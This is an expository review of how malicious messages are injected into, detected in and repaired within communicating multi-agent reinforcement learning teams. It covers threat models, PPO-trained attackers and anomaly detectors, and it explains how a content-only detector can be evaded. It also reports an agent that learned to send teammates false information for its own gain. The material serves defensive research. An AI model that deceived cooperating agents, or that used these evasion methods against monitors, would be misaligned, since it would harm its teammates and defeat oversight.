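# Detecting and Reconstructing Malicious Messages in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

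## Learned messages between agents and how they can be corrupted

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment, using rewards to improve their behavior. In communicative systems, the agents also exchange messages, usually short vectors of numbers. Most of these systems learn the content of the messages too, so no engineer decides what a given number stands for. Messages are useful when each agent perceives only part of the environment, but an adversary can exploit them, because an agent that has learned to act on a teammate's messages will also act on false ones. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a message filter, a pair of neural networks placed between senders and receivers. An anomaly detector estimates the probability that each message is malicious, and a message reconstructor replaces suspect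 messages with estimates of the originals.

In a map that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed for the strategy game StarCraft II, a team depends on one agent's messages to find the enemy. The map, from *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, has one Overseer, a flying scout without weapons, and two Roaches, which can fight. Together they have to kill four enemy Reapers. The Overseer starts each episode with the Reapers at a random point on the map, and the Roaches start at another random point. A separate learning agent controls each unit. Wang and colleagues cut the units' sight range from 9 to 2, so the Roaches can't see the Reapers until they are very close. Only the Overseer can tell the Roaches where the Reapers are, and if its message gives the wrong location, the Roaches have nothing to check it against.

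The game itself provides no channel for such a message. The channel is part of the learning algorithm, and its weaknesses come from there too. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the benchmark from which Wang and colleagues took their set-up, adapts the game for decentralised control of single units. *SMACv2* (2022), which describes a later version of the benchmark, notes that the original gives units no explicit means of communication at test time.

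### The formal model

Researchers usually describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Xue and colleagues use the variant with communication, which is a tuple of ten elements:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, R, \Upsilon, O, C, \mathcal{N}, \gamma \rangle$$

At every time step the environment is in some state $s$ from the set $\mathcal{S}$. In StarCraft, the state includes the position and health of every unit. Agent $i$, one of the $N$ agents in the set $\mathcal{N}$, receives only a partial observation from the set $\Upsilon$, according to the observation function $O(s,i)$. Its history $\tau_i$ contains its past observations and actions. The agent has two policies, which assign probabilities to the available options based on this history and the incoming message $m_i^{in}$. The action policy $p_i(a_i \mid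 \tau_i, m_i^{in})$ selects an action $a_i$ from $\mathcal{A}$, and the message policy $v_i(m_i^{out} \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in})$ selects an outgoing message $m_i^{out}$ from the message space $\mathcal{M}$.

The communication protocol $C$ connects the two ends. It takes the outgoing messages of the whole team and combines them into the one incoming message that agent $i$ reads. The joint action $\mathbf{a}$ of all agents moves the environment to its next state $s'$ with probability $\mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, and every agent receives the same reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$. Training aims at the highest expected team return,

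$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Read literally, the definition is circular: an agent's outgoing message depends on its incoming one, which depends on everyone's outgoing messages. Actual systems break the circle with time. Either a message arrives one step after its sending, or the agents go through several rounds of exchange before they act.

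Exact solutions are impractical for all but tiny problems. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, a difficulty that the single-agent versions do not share. Communication can make coordination easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), agents that can communicate directly need only exchange their local observations to reach optimal control. But raw observations are bulky, and Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, cite limits on bandwidth, size, weight and power as reasons to learn a more compact protocol. Such a protocol reduces traffic but makes messages harder for people to interpret, since someone who reads three learned numbers cannot easily tell whether they are true.

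A malicious message is one that an attacker has altered or replaced to lower the team return. It works by distorting the receiving agent's estimates of how good its actions are. In many of these systems, an agent computes a Q-value for each action, which is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards, and takes the action with the highest value. Xue and colleagues give an example with three actions whose Q-values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.76. A malicious message raises the third value to 0.93, so the agent takes the third action instead of the second, although nothing in the environment has changed. An error of any size matters only if it changes which action has the highest value, so a small error can be enough when the top two values are close.

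### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Most cooperative teams learn through centralised training for decentralised execution, in which training may use more information than the agents will have when they act. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) places this approach between full centralisation, where the agents pool everything even while acting, and full decentralisation, where they never pool anything. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a training phase that can use anything the agents lack at execution, including one another's policies and a joint estimate of value, and that typically runs in a simulator.

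One common design uses a critic, a network that estimates how good the situation is for the team. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic may evaluate $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which takes the full state and all agents' actions as input, while each agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ uses only the local observation $o_i$ and any messages the task allows. The critic is no longer used after training. On the Overseer map, the training program can read the Reapers' coordinates directly from the game to judge whether a Roach moved well. In a real episode, the Roach has only its own view and its incoming message.

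In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), agents train together in a safe environment where all messages are benign, and the attacker appears only after deployment. The agents are vulnerable because training never penalised them for trusting messages. But the simulator also helps a defender, because it can record which messages an attacker altered and what they originally contained.

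### How CommNet, TarMAC and NDQ combine messages

Xue and colleagues attack and defend three systems with different protocols. The choice of protocol determines how much influence one bad sender has.

The simplest protocol is an average. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced CommNet, in which each agent's network carries an internal vector $h$, its hidden state. With $J$ agents in the team, agent $j$ receives the mean of the others' vectors:

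$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

Averaging is differentiable, so the training signal can pass backwards from one agent's action, through the channel, into the networks of the agents that sent the messages, and this is how agents learn what to send. In one test, five agents were drawn at random from a pool of 500. Each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only its own identity. After reinforcement learning, CommNet teams pulled 94 percent of the levers on average, against 59 percent for teams without communication.

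Averaging gives every sender's message equal weight, but a malicious agent can still distort the result. When an agent averages the messages from its $J-1$ teammates, changing one message by $\Delta$ changes the mean by $\Delta/(J-1)$, which is half of $\Delta$ in a team of three. If message size is unlimited, a single sender can therefore produce any mean it likes by sending a sufficiently extreme value. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that steers by the average of the GPS coordinates it receives, which one teammate can send off course with extreme values.

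Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, replaced the equal weights with learned ones. Each message has two parts, a signature $k_i$ that encodes what kind of agent the message is meant for and a value $v_i$ that carries the content. The receiver $j$ produces a query vector $q_j$ from its own hidden state and compares it with every signature:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i$$

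Here $d_k$ is the length of the signature, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. This weighting is a form of attention, the mechanism that also underlies large language models. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) classifies TarMAC as targeted communication, in which agents choose their addressees rather than broadcasting to everyone or to fixed neighbours. But the targeting is soft, because every message still goes to every agent and the signature affects only how strongly each agent weighs it.

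Since the sender produces the signature, a malicious agent can try to increase its message's weight as well as change the content. If a receiver has two messages with equal scores, each has a weight of one half. If one sender then alters its signature so that its score rises by 3, its message's weight becomes $e^3/(e^3+1)$, or about 95 percent, leaving the other message with only about 5 percent of the mixture. To do this, the sender has to find a signature that resembles the receiver's query, which it does not observe.

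Wang and colleagues designed NDQ (for "nearly decomposable Q-functions") so that agents act alone most of the time and communicate little. The sender draws its message to agent $j$ from a Gaussian distribution, and an encoder network computes the mean from the sender's history. The encoder's training objective includes two terms for messages. The first rewards messages that carry information about which action the receiver should select, given what the receiver already has. The second pulls the mean of every message towards zero unless the first term keeps it away. Entries near zero carry little information, so the system can drop them. On six StarCraft II maps, with messages of three numbers each, Wang and colleagues cut 80 percent of the messages without a significant loss of performance. When they cut all of them, the win rates fell steeply.

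In a smaller task from the same paper, two agents walk down separate corridors and earn a reward only if they reach the goal at the same moment. Without messages, an otherwise similar method lost about half the games. With NDQ, the agent that first arrives next to the goal stops and repeatedly sends a single number, 5.24 in the episode that Wang and colleagues show, until the other agent signals that it is in place too. Then both step forward. A forged copy of the second agent's signal would make the first agent step forward too early, and the team would earn nothing. Because protocols of this kind send few messages, the receiver has few others that could reveal the contradiction.

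### Proximal policy optimization

Both the attacker and the anomaly detector in Xue and colleagues' work learn through proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which is a policy-gradient method. Such methods run the current policy for a while, record its actions and the rewards that followed, and then adjust the network to make actions with good results more probable. Adjusting the network several times on the same batch saves the effort of collecting more experience, but Schulman and colleagues observed that it often produces updates so large that they ruin the policy.

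PPO's remedy needs two quantities. The probability ratio compares the new policy with the one that collected the batch,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and equals 1 before any change. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the chosen action turned out than the average to expect in that state; it is negative for a choice that did worse. Training then maximises the average of

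$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where the clip function cuts the ratio to the range between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$.

Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.3 and the new one gives it 0.6, the advantage is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The ratio is 2, which clipping cuts to 1.5. The unclipped product is 4 and the clipped one is 3, so the term is the smaller value, 3. Raising the probability further leaves the term at 3, so this sample adds no gradient in that direction. If the advantage is −2 instead, the products are −4 and −3, and the minimum is −4. The objective therefore applies the full penalty when a bad action has become more likely, and the gradient lowers that action's probability. Clipping removes the benefit of moving too far on one batch, but other samples in the batch can still push the ratio outside the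 range.

Schulman and colleagues compared settings on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result on each task as 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint, and 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Xue and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.5, which allows much larger steps, and give no comparison with smaller values. In their use of the method, the attacker's "action" is the vector that goes into the malicious message, and the detector's is the decision to flag a message or let it pass.

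### Threat models

A claim that a team withstands malicious messages means little unless we know what the attacker can do. Papers differ in their assumptions about the attacker more than their shared terms suggest.

An attacker can corrupt messages by taking over the agent that sends them or by tampering with the channel between agents. Encryption protects the channel, but Sun and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop an attacker who has hacked the sender and alters messages before they go out. Standen and colleagues also distinguish altering intercepted messages from injecting new ones. In Xue and colleagues' model, a benign agent sends the messages its trained policy produces, and a malicious agent is one the attacker controls. The attacker changes only the malicious agent's outgoing messages, so the agent still moves and attacks according to the policy it learned as a benign agent,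 which makes it hard to identify. Sun and colleagues argue that an agent with corrupted actions earns visibly poor rewards, whereas one with corrupted messages behaves normally while its teammates make mistakes.

The permitted size of the change matters just as much. Much of the work on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a neural network, assumes small changes, and Standen and colleagues do the same by capping the distance between the original and altered messages. Sun and colleagues object that realistic attacks often exceed such a cap. Replacing one word in a sentence can move its numerical representation a long way and still leave an ordinary sentence. They therefore allow arbitrary replacement and limit the number of corrupted messages instead. Xue and colleagues penalise the attacker for distance from the original but set no maximum distance.

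Attacks also differ in how many agents they reach. A corrupted broadcast affects every receiver, while a single-victim attack changes only what one agent receives. Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victims' networks and can compute which change to a message would shift their decisions most. A black-box attacker doesn't have the networks and must learn from the effects of its messages. Xue and colleagues chose the black-box setting because they consider the white-box setting too idealistic for many real situations, while Standen and colleagues chose the white-box setting to find the worst case. Both choices are defensible, but good results against a black-box attacker do not carry over to an attacker who has obtained a copy of the networks, and every robot in a fleet carries one.

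| Threat model | Point of entry | Size of the change | Receivers affected | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Sender | Penalty grows with distance | All, through the protocol | Black-box |
| Sun and colleagues | Sender or channel | Arbitrary, in fewer than half of the messages an agent receives | Any agent | Either |
| Standen and colleagues | Channel | Capped distance | One victim at a time | White-box |

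Sun and colleagues' limit on the number of corrupted messages is strict for small teams. An agent in a team of $N$ receives $N-1$ messages, and the attacker may corrupt $C$ of them, with $C < (N-1)/2$. The limit therefore permits no corrupted messages in a team of three, such as the Overseer's, and one in a team of four. Xue and colleagues work outside this limit, with one malicious agent among three and, in further experiments, two among four. On the Overseer map, a majority of honest senders would not be enough anyway, because if the Overseer is malicious, the two Roaches can agree with each other and still not know where the Reapers are.

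Xue and colleagues complete their model with two further assumptions. The first, which they call Byzantine failure, is that the agents have imperfect information about who is malicious. The name comes from fault-tolerant computing, where it refers to a component failing in arbitrary ways, possibly while appearing normal. In practice, the benign agents start out not knowing which agents are malicious. A malicious agent can also alternate between honest and harmful messages, so past honest messages are little evidence that an agent is benign, and a defence has to judge the messages themselves.

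The second assumption, concealment, is that malicious agents neither communicate nor cooperate with one another during an attack, to stay covert. This simplifies the problem considerably, since the same method can then train each attacker separately, but it is the more doubtful of the two assumptions. Sun and colleagues count collaboration between attackers among the main difficulties of the field. Attackers can also collaborate without leaving any trace in the traffic, because an adversary who controls two agents can train their policies jointly beforehand.

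## How an attacker learns harmful messages

A message filter learns from examples of malicious messages, and a team that has never been attacked has none. The filter's anomaly detector needs messages labelled malicious or benign, and its message reconstructor needs altered messages paired with their originals. Xue and colleagues generate this data by training an attacker first. They train a team to communicate, pick one agent at random to be malicious, and train a network to corrupt that agent's messages. In their CommNet experiments, they freeze this network once the team return has fallen to a preset threshold, and it keeps attacking while the filter trains. The filter therefore learns what one particular attacker sends, including any quirks of its method.

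### Early attacks

An agent can learn to deceive its teammates even if nobody rewards it for deception. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained cooperative teams on grid tasks, such as visiting every free cell. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one, which trained only for its own reward while the others stopped learning. In the basic coverage task, it learned to send false information about the cells it had covered. Its average return was 103.7 with communication and 45.5 without, while its teammates' average fell from 67.1 to 45.6. The advantage disappeared when the agents did not compete for the same cells or when the teammates resumed training. Xue and colleagues inaccurately describe this work as an attack with random noise, but the agent learned its messages by a policy-gradient method.

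Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained an interpreter network to recover a sender's observation from its message. The interpreter was much more accurate on cooperative agents' messages than on those of the self-interested agent, which had learned its own encoding. A detector could look for such differences, though the self-interested agent had no incentive to hide them.

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attacks systems whose agents share the intermediate outputs of their perception networks. The attacker adds a perturbation of limited size to a message. Random noise of the same size had no effect, and the attack weakened with more benign agents. The agents were not trained with reinforcement learning, so the attack had to cause a wrong output, whereas Xue and colleagues' attacker has to make a team act badly over a whole episode.

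### The attacker's policy

In Xue and colleagues' model, a malicious agent keeps its action policy and its message policy and gains a third, the adversarial policy $\xi$, which produces an adversarial vector $\delta_i$:

$$\xi(\delta_i \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in}, m_i^{out})$$

The attacker's inputs are the agent's history $\tau_i$, the message the agent has received and the honest message it would have sent. Because the attacker has the honest message, it can adapt the distortion to that message's content. On the Overseer map, for instance, it could learn to shift a report of enemies in the north differently from a report of enemies in the south.

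A network with three layers of 64 neurons computes the mean of a multivariate Gaussian distribution, and the attacker draws $\delta_i$ from it. Xue and colleagues chose a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and variance, so it adds no further assumptions about the vector. The random draws let the attacker try different messages during training. The covariance matrix $\Lambda$ stays fixed, so even a fully trained attacker sends varying messages in identical situations. This probably helps the filter, because it receives a spread of altered messages around each mean.

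Xue and colleagues give two rules for combining the vector with the intended message:

$$m_i^{adv} = (1-\omega)\,m_i^{out} + \omega\,\delta_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad m_i^{adv} = m_i^{out} + \delta_i$$

Suppose the intended message is the number 2 and the attacker draws 6. With $\omega = 0.25$, the weighted rule gives $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 6 = 3$, and the sum gives 8. The weight $\omega$ limits the damage only if $\delta_i$ is also limited. Otherwise, the attacker can turn the 2 into a 10 under the weighted rule by producing 34. At $\omega = 1$, the adversarial vector replaces the message. Xue and colleagues don't state which rule or which $\omega$ their experiments use, so it is hard to judge how much of the original remained in the messages that their filter had to repair.

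### The attacker's objective

The attacker's reward is the negative of the team reward $r$. Training maximises the clipped PPO objective minus a penalty for straying from the intended message:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert m^{out} - m^{adv}\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is PPO's probability ratio for the drawn vector $\delta$. The advantage is

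$$A = -r + V(e') - V(e),$$

where $e$ stands for the attacker's three inputs, $e'$ for the same inputs one step later, and $V$ for a second learned function, which estimates the negative of the team's future return. (The formula as Xue and colleagues print it omits the discount factor on $V(e')$.)

If a team of predators earns 10 points for each prey it catches, and the attacker expects it to earn another 25 points, then $V(e) = -25$. The attacker sends a message, and the team catches nothing on that step. If the attacker now expects the team to earn 22 more points, the advantage is $0 - 22 + 25 = 3$, and PPO makes such messages more likely. If the team instead catches a prey and the attacker expects 17 more points, the advantage is $-10 - 17 + 25 = -2$, and PPO makes such messages less likely. The attacker can learn this way without being told what its teammates' messages mean or which lie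 would be useful.

The penalty is meant to keep the altered messages inconspicuous, but it is small because Xue and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001. Changing each of three numbers by 1 gives a penalty of 0.003, and changing each by 10 gives 0.3, which is little next to an advantage of several points. In the one case they visualise, the attacked messages look quite different from the originals, which may have made the filter's task easy. Xue and colleagues report no other value of $\alpha$, so their results give little indication of how well the filter would work against an attacker that changes messages less.

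The fixed covariance has a further consequence. Under the additive rule, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert f\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda),$$

where $f$ is the mean that the network computes and $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances. Training can shrink $f$ but not $\Lambda$. The attacker therefore adds noise even when it would lose nothing by sending the honest message. Xue and colleagues warn of malicious agents that alternate between honest and harmful messages, but the attacker they train has no way to choose honesty for a step, and their filter gets no practice against one that does.

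### Why frozen teammates make the attack easier

If the teammates kept learning, the effect of a given lie would change during training. Xue and colleagues freeze them, so their reactions become a fixed part of the attacker's environment, like the movements of the enemy units. Let $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s, \delta)$ be the probability that the frozen team chooses joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ when the attacker uses $\delta$, with the agents' histories counted as part of the state. The attacker then faces a decision problem with the following transitions and rewards:

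$$P_\xi(s' \mid s, \delta) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s, \delta)\,\mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}), \qquad R_\xi(s, \delta) = -\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s, \delta)\,R(s, \mathbf{a})$$

This is an ordinary Markov decision process with a single decision-maker, and standard reinforcement learning applies.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) used the same reduction for contests between two simulated robots. The transitions of the reduced problem depend on the victim's hidden policy, so even an attacker that knows the rules of the contest has to learn by trial and error. The paper's attackers, also trained with PPO, needed less than 3 percent of the time steps used to train their victims. The paper considers a frozen victim realistic because operators of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it. But a frozen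 message filter also becomes part of the attacker's environment, and an attacker can retrain against it.

Xue and colleagues call the resulting messages optimal, which is too strong a claim. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies the reduction to an attacker who alters what a single agent observes. In theory, the best policy for the reduced problem is the strongest possible attack. But the paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when describing its trained attacker, because a neural network only approximates that policy. Xue and colleagues' attacker is further limited because it has access only to its own history and messages, not the full state. A filter that stops this strong attack may therefore still fail against a stronger one.

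The reduction also works for attackers with other aims. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers attackers who want the victim to follow a chosen target policy, regardless of how this affects its reward. If a filter's training data come only from attackers that minimise team return, the data may not include the messages that such an attacker would send.

### From an altered message to a changed action

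Xue and colleagues trace one attack on NDQ in a StarCraft II task where three Banelings have to blow up a Hydralisk before a Medivac can restore its health. The three together are only just strong enough to do this, so they have to coordinate. Agent 0 is malicious. Its message policy computes the honest message, the adversarial policy draws a vector, and agent 0 sends a mixture of the two instead of the honest message. Agent 1 combines what it receives with its own history and computes a value for each of its eight actions. Among the actions that are legal at that moment, action 3 has the highest value when the message is honest, but the malicious message changes the values so that agent 1 chooses action 1 instead.

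For small changes, one can write down when such a switch happens. Let $\Delta m$ be the change in the message that agent 1 receives, and let $g$ be the gradient of $Q(a_1) - Q(a_3)$ with respect to that message. The agent switches from action 3 to action 1 when

$$g \cdot \Delta m > Q(a_3) - Q(a_1).$$

The left side depends on both the size and the direction of the change. Suppose the values differ by 0.14 and $g$ has length 0.2. A change of length 1 in the best direction moves the difference by 0.2, which is enough to cause a switch. In a message of 64 numbers, a change of the same length in a random direction typically moves it by only $0.2/\sqrt{64} = 0.025$.

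This helps to explain why random noise did little damage in Xue and colleagues' experiments. When their attack on CommNet began, the adversarial network was untrained, so its output was essentially noise, and the team's performance did not obviously drop. The return fell only as the attacker learned. Noise also pushes the team in a different direction at every step, and the team can often recover from an occasional wrong move. A trained attacker can keep pushing in the same direction for as long as that helps it. Gleave and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a game where one robot has to block another's path. Opponents that moved at random won less than 1 percent of the time, while a trained attacker won 86 percent of the time. A detector trained on random noise would therefore learn to find messages that are mostly harmless.

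### Size, timing and number of altered messages

An attack can change the victim's action without hurting the team, because other actions may lead to much the same outcome, especially for a well-trained agent that has learned several ways to reach its goal. Standen and colleagues therefore distinguish an attack's success, a change in the victim's action, from its impact, the effect on the team's performance. The usual gradient-based attack treats every change of action as equally good. Standen and colleagues propose two alternatives for their white-box attacker. With the maximum loss, the attacker aims for the action that the victim considers worst, which is harder to induce but does more damage. With the weighted loss, it favours actions in proportion to how bad they are, as a compromise between success and impact.

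In their account, how easy an attack is to detect depends on how large each change is, how often the attacker strikes and how many messages it alters each time. To do more damage with fewer alterations, they use gradients to estimate which messages, victim and time steps are most sensitive.

The experiments covered thirty scenarios with undefended teams, combining five environments, two communication methods and three attack rates. Some teams shared raw observations, while others used Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), in which agents choose each message from a small fixed set. In a small traffic simulation with shared observations, where cars must avoid colliding at a junction, the attacks' success and impact differed greatly. The table compares the maximum-loss attack with an older rule that times attacks by the ratio between the victim's highest and lowest action values. The reward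 without any attack was −1.33.

| Steps attacked | Older rule: actions changed | Older rule: reward | Maximum loss: actions changed | Maximum loss: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 100% | −1.42 | 39% | −3.24 |
| About 50% | 100% | −1.54 | 55% | −9.82 |
| About 75% | 100% | −1.48 | 63% | −18.3 |

The older rule changed the victim's action every time but hardly affected the team, presumably because it attacked when the choice of action didn't matter. The number of changed actions is therefore a poor measure of danger for a detector, and the effect of a missed message can range from nothing to a collision.

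Infrequent attacks can also do most of the damage that frequent ones do. In a larger version with up to 20 cars, the weighted-loss attack lowered the reward from −28.2 to −169.8 when used at about a quarter of the steps, and to −190.4 when used at about three quarters. A detector that waits for a sender to build up a record of suspicious messages could therefore react too late.

Standen and colleagues report that their methods made attacks more effective in half of the thirty scenarios. Choosing messages by gradient worked about as well as choosing them at random, or better, in 29 scenarios, but in some of those neither method had a significant effect. In the larger traffic simulation with shared observations, an older timing rule, with a reward of −261.1, did more damage at the highest rate than either of their attacks. RIAL teams were much harder to disrupt, and in one version of a predator-prey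 game, none of the new attacks had a significant effect on them.

Some attacks helped their victims. In a navigation task with shared observations, the maximum-loss attack at the lowest rate raised the reward from 1.56 to 1.98. Standen and colleagues attribute such cases to agents that had settled on mediocre strategies, so forcing them to change actions could improve their results. They acknowledge that this undermines their assumption that victims are well trained. The assumption matters because aiming for the action with the lowest estimated value does the most harm only if the estimates are right.

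For teams that use a fixed set of messages, Standen and colleagues suggest replacing any invalid message with the nearest valid one, though they did not test this defence. In their RIAL teams, a message is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so neighbouring messages are 2 apart. The defence would completely undo any change shorter than 1, because the original would still be the nearest valid message. Their attacks could change a message by at most 1. An attacker without that cap could still substitute one valid message for another, and a detector would then have to recognise the substitute by its content.

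## Detecting malicious messages

Xue and colleagues' anomaly detector is a network of the same size as the attacker's. It takes a single outgoing message $m_i$ and computes, from its content alone, a probability $h_d(m_i)$ that the message is malicious. The filter then flags the message with that probability. Unflagged messages go straight to the communication protocol, while flagged messages go to the message reconstructor, which sends the protocol its estimate instead. If one of three CommNet predators is malicious and the detector flags only that predator's message, each of the other two averages one reconstructed message and one unchanged message.

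Xue and colleagues' overview places the filter after the protocol, where it corrects the combined message that reaches each receiver, but their detailed design places it before the protocol, where it inspects each sender's message separately. Inspecting messages separately should make detection easier. With CommNet, which averages messages, a filter after the protocol would have to find a smaller change mixed with honest content.

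Because the flag is a random draw, the same message can pass at one step and be flagged at the next. If the detector flags a malicious message with probability 0.8, it misses the message one time in five. The chance of catching ten such messages in a row is $0.8^{10}$, about 11 percent. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would catch all ten, but it would also flag every honest message that scores above it. Random flags are useful during training because PPO has to try both decisions to learn which leads to a higher team return. Xue and colleagues don't describe switching to a fixed threshold after training.

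### What a single message leaves out

The detector computes each message's probability from that message's content alone. It doesn't use the sender's identity or past messages, the receiver's observation, or the other messages sent at the same step. Xue and colleagues feed it all the messages as a batch, but this only speeds up the computation.

A message can therefore be false without looking unusual. On the Overseer map, an honest Overseer reports Reapers in the north whenever they are there. A malicious Overseer can send the same numbers when the Reapers are in the south. The network computes the same probability for both reports because its input is the same. The observation of a Roach in the north could expose the lie, but the detector doesn't have it.

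Let $\pi$ be the share of messages that are malicious, and let $p_{mal}(m)$ and $p_{ben}(m)$ be the probabilities of message $m$ among malicious and benign messages. The best possible estimate from content alone is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid m) = \frac{\pi\, p_{mal}(m)}{\pi\, p_{mal}(m) + (1-\pi)\, p_{ben}(m)}.$$

If an attacker sends each message as often as benign agents do, but in the wrong situations, the two probabilities are equal and the estimate is $\pi$ for every message. No detector of this kind could then do better than guessing, however large its network. This attack is particularly easy in NDQ because most honest messages are close to zero, so an agent can withhold a warning by sending zeros and still look normal.

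Xue and colleagues penalised their attacker only slightly for changing messages, which gave it little incentive to keep the changes small. The altered messages evidently differed enough in content for detection to help, because the defence performed poorly when the researchers replaced the detector with a random choice of which agent's message to repair.

The name "anomaly detector" is also slightly misleading. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, distinguishes two ways to detect intruders on computer networks. Anomaly detection learns what is normal and treats anything unusual as suspect, while signature detection looks for patterns its designers have already decided are harmful. Xue and colleagues' detector learns from labelled examples of a known attack, so it is closer to signature detection. It may generalise to similar attacks, but it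 has no general model of honest messages to compare new ones with.

### How often a flag is right

A detector with fairly low error rates can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose it flags 90 percent of malicious messages and 10 percent of benign ones. In a team of three with one agent that lies at every step, 100 of every 300 messages are malicious. The detector flags 90 of them and 20 of the 200 benign messages, so about 82 percent of its flags are right. In a team of twenty with one such agent, 100 of every 2,000 messages are malicious. The detector flags 90 of them and 190 of the 1,900 benign messages, so only about 32 percent of its flags are right.

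With $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

When attacks are rare, $f$ matters much more than $d$. In the team of twenty, perfect detection would raise the share of correct flags only from 32 to 34 percent. To get back to 82 percent, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Axelsson considered a more extreme case, a small computer network with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of the alarms would be real.

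Attackers can make this worse by lying less often. If the malicious agent in the team of three lies at only one step in ten, one message in thirty is malicious and the share of correct flags drops from 82 to 24 percent. The detector's probabilities also depend on how common malicious messages were in training. Suppose a message has a 50 percent probability of being malicious when one message in three is malicious. Its content has doubled the odds from 1:2 to 1:1. When one message in twenty is malicious, the same content moves the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, a probability of less than 10 percent. A detector moved from the small team to the large one without adjustment would therefore greatly overestimate the probability that a message is malicious.

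Axelsson worried that a security officer who sees too many false alarms will start to ignore them. A message filter acts on every flag without human review, so the harm from a false alarm depends on how much the reconstructor changes honest messages. Even 190 false alarms may do little harm if the messages come back nearly unchanged, but if the reconstructor distorts them, the filter could harm the team even when there is no attack.

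### Checking messages against one another

Two drones flying side by side over the same field should report similar things. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses this expectation to estimate whether each sender is truthful. Each message contains a compressed description of what the sender observes and a measure of its uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, models how these descriptions vary from place to place. It learns how strongly two agents' descriptions should correlate, given their relative positions.

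Each receiver compares three hypotheses about every sender. The first is that the sender's message is truthful, so it should correlate with messages from the sender's neighbours as the model predicts. The second is that the message is a plausible lie, which describes a scene that could exist but is unrelated to the sender's location. The third is that the message is an implausible lie, which can be anything the message format allows.

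A simplified case with one number per message shows why the comparison helps. Suppose honest messages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and two neighbours' messages should have a correlation of 0.9. One sends 1 and the other sends −1. Each number is ordinary on its own, but the pair is about 3,500 times more probable if the messages are unrelated than if both senders are honest. If both had sent 1, the pair would have been nearly 4 times more probable if both senders were honest than if the messages were unrelated. Two contradictory messages aren't enough to identify which sender lied, so the method needs further evidence, such as a third neighbour's message or the receiver's own observation.

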